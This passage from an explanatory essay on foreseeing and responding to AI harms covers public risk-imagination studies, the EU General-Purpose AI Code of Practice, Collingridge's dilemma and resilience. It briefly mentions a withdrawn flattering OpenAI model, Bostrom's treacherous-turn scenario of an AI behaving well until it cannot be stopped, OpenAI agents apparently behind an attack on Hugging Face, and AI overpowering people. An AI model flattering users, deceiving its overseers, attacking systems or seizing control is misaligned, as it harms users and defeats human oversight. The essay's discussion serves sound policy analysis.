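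Kimon Kieslich, Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos asked 106 members of the American public to write short stories about a future with personal chatbots. The effects people imagined varied with their background and their attitude to AI, which suggests that a narrow group of forecasters will miss some effects.

The public also overlooks some AI risks. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans scenarios based on real incidents, all involving a fictional AI tool. Most knew about failures they could see in an answer, such as made-up facts, but they were often unaware of failures that began with the developer, such as careless data collection or a poor release decision. Users may therefore be good at describing what goes wrong for them but poor at explaining why, while many AI researchers have had the opposite problem.

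These studies show that more varied people and better prompts produce more varied lists. They did not check whether the extra entries later came true, and a longer list nearly always has more false alarms. Researchers could now score AHA!'s 2023 examples and an expert list of the same length against the incidents since then.

### What the EU asks developers to look for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, includes commitments to do some of this searching. Signing is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

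Developers who sign the chapter on safety must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They analyse the nature and sources of these other risks and decide which are "systemic", meaning roughly that they come from the model's advanced capabilities and could do significant harm on a large scale.

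The Code suggests sources such as incident databases, forecasts, expert panels, and interviews or surveys with the public, especially vulnerable groups. It also recommends open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. If a developer has reason to think that its model was involved in someone's death, it must report this within ten days, or within fifteen days for serious harm to physical or mental health.

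A developer following the Code in 2024 would have had to consider public health, and might have thought of people who come to depend on a chatbot. But developers decide for themselves whether a risk is systemic, and with few known cases, a developer could reasonably have decided that dependence was not. The duty to report deaths would probably have helped more, because one regulator would have received reports of separate cases.

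### When the first injury comes too late

The main objection to learning from real use is that somebody usually has to get hurt first. For most harms, the total damage depends on how quickly people notice and respond. If a fault injures ten people a day, fixing it in five days means 50 injuries, while fixing it in two years means 7,300. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days, but Facebook took more than two years to remove the worst weights from its feed.

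Speed doesn't help with a harm that nobody can undo, and a quiet record is little comfort. If the chance of a catastrophe were 26 per cent every year, the chance of ten years without one would be

(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

Ten years without an incident are just enough to rule out a yearly risk of 26 per cent by the usual statistical standard, but they provide almost no evidence for or against a risk of 1 per cent.

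Observing real use can give warning if smaller failures of the same kind come first, as they did before the Hugging Face attack. But Bostrom's treacherous turn is a scenario in which an AI behaves well until people can no longer stop it. If he is right, incident records will look good until then, so anyone worried about this danger also needs theory and deliberate testing.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with relying on forecasts. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't tell what needs changing. By the time they can tell, it is so widespread that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads and could not foresee how cars would reshape cities.

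Collingridge recommended choices that are easy to reverse. OpenAI could undo its April 2025 update in about a day because it still had the previous version. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't recall them once people have made copies.

Another response is to prepare for harms without knowing exactly what they will be. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think aligning some models and restricting access to others will not be enough. They also expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI does, which would leave time to strengthen institutions.

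For example, a bank that phones customers back before making a large transfer is protected against a cloned voice, no matter who made it or how good it is, so the bank doesn't have to predict what the next model will be able to do.

Resilience also requires organisations to work together after a failure. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect this coordination. Each company would bear the cost of preparing, while the benefits would be spread across society. Mengesha proposes borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic planning by setting up shared procedures and permanent bodies before an emergency. In July 2026, Hugging Face contacted the FBI about an attack before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. A standing channel between AI companies might have helped them link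 the attack to those agents sooner.

Resilience can replace prediction for some harms more than for others. Vaccine stockpiles and good hospitals could keep an engineered epidemic from becoming a catastrophe, so that people could recover from it and study it. They would not help against an AI that had already overpowered everyone. Kapoor and colleagues think human institutions will slow AI's effects enough to make this avoidable, whereas Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared a system that institutions could not slow down.
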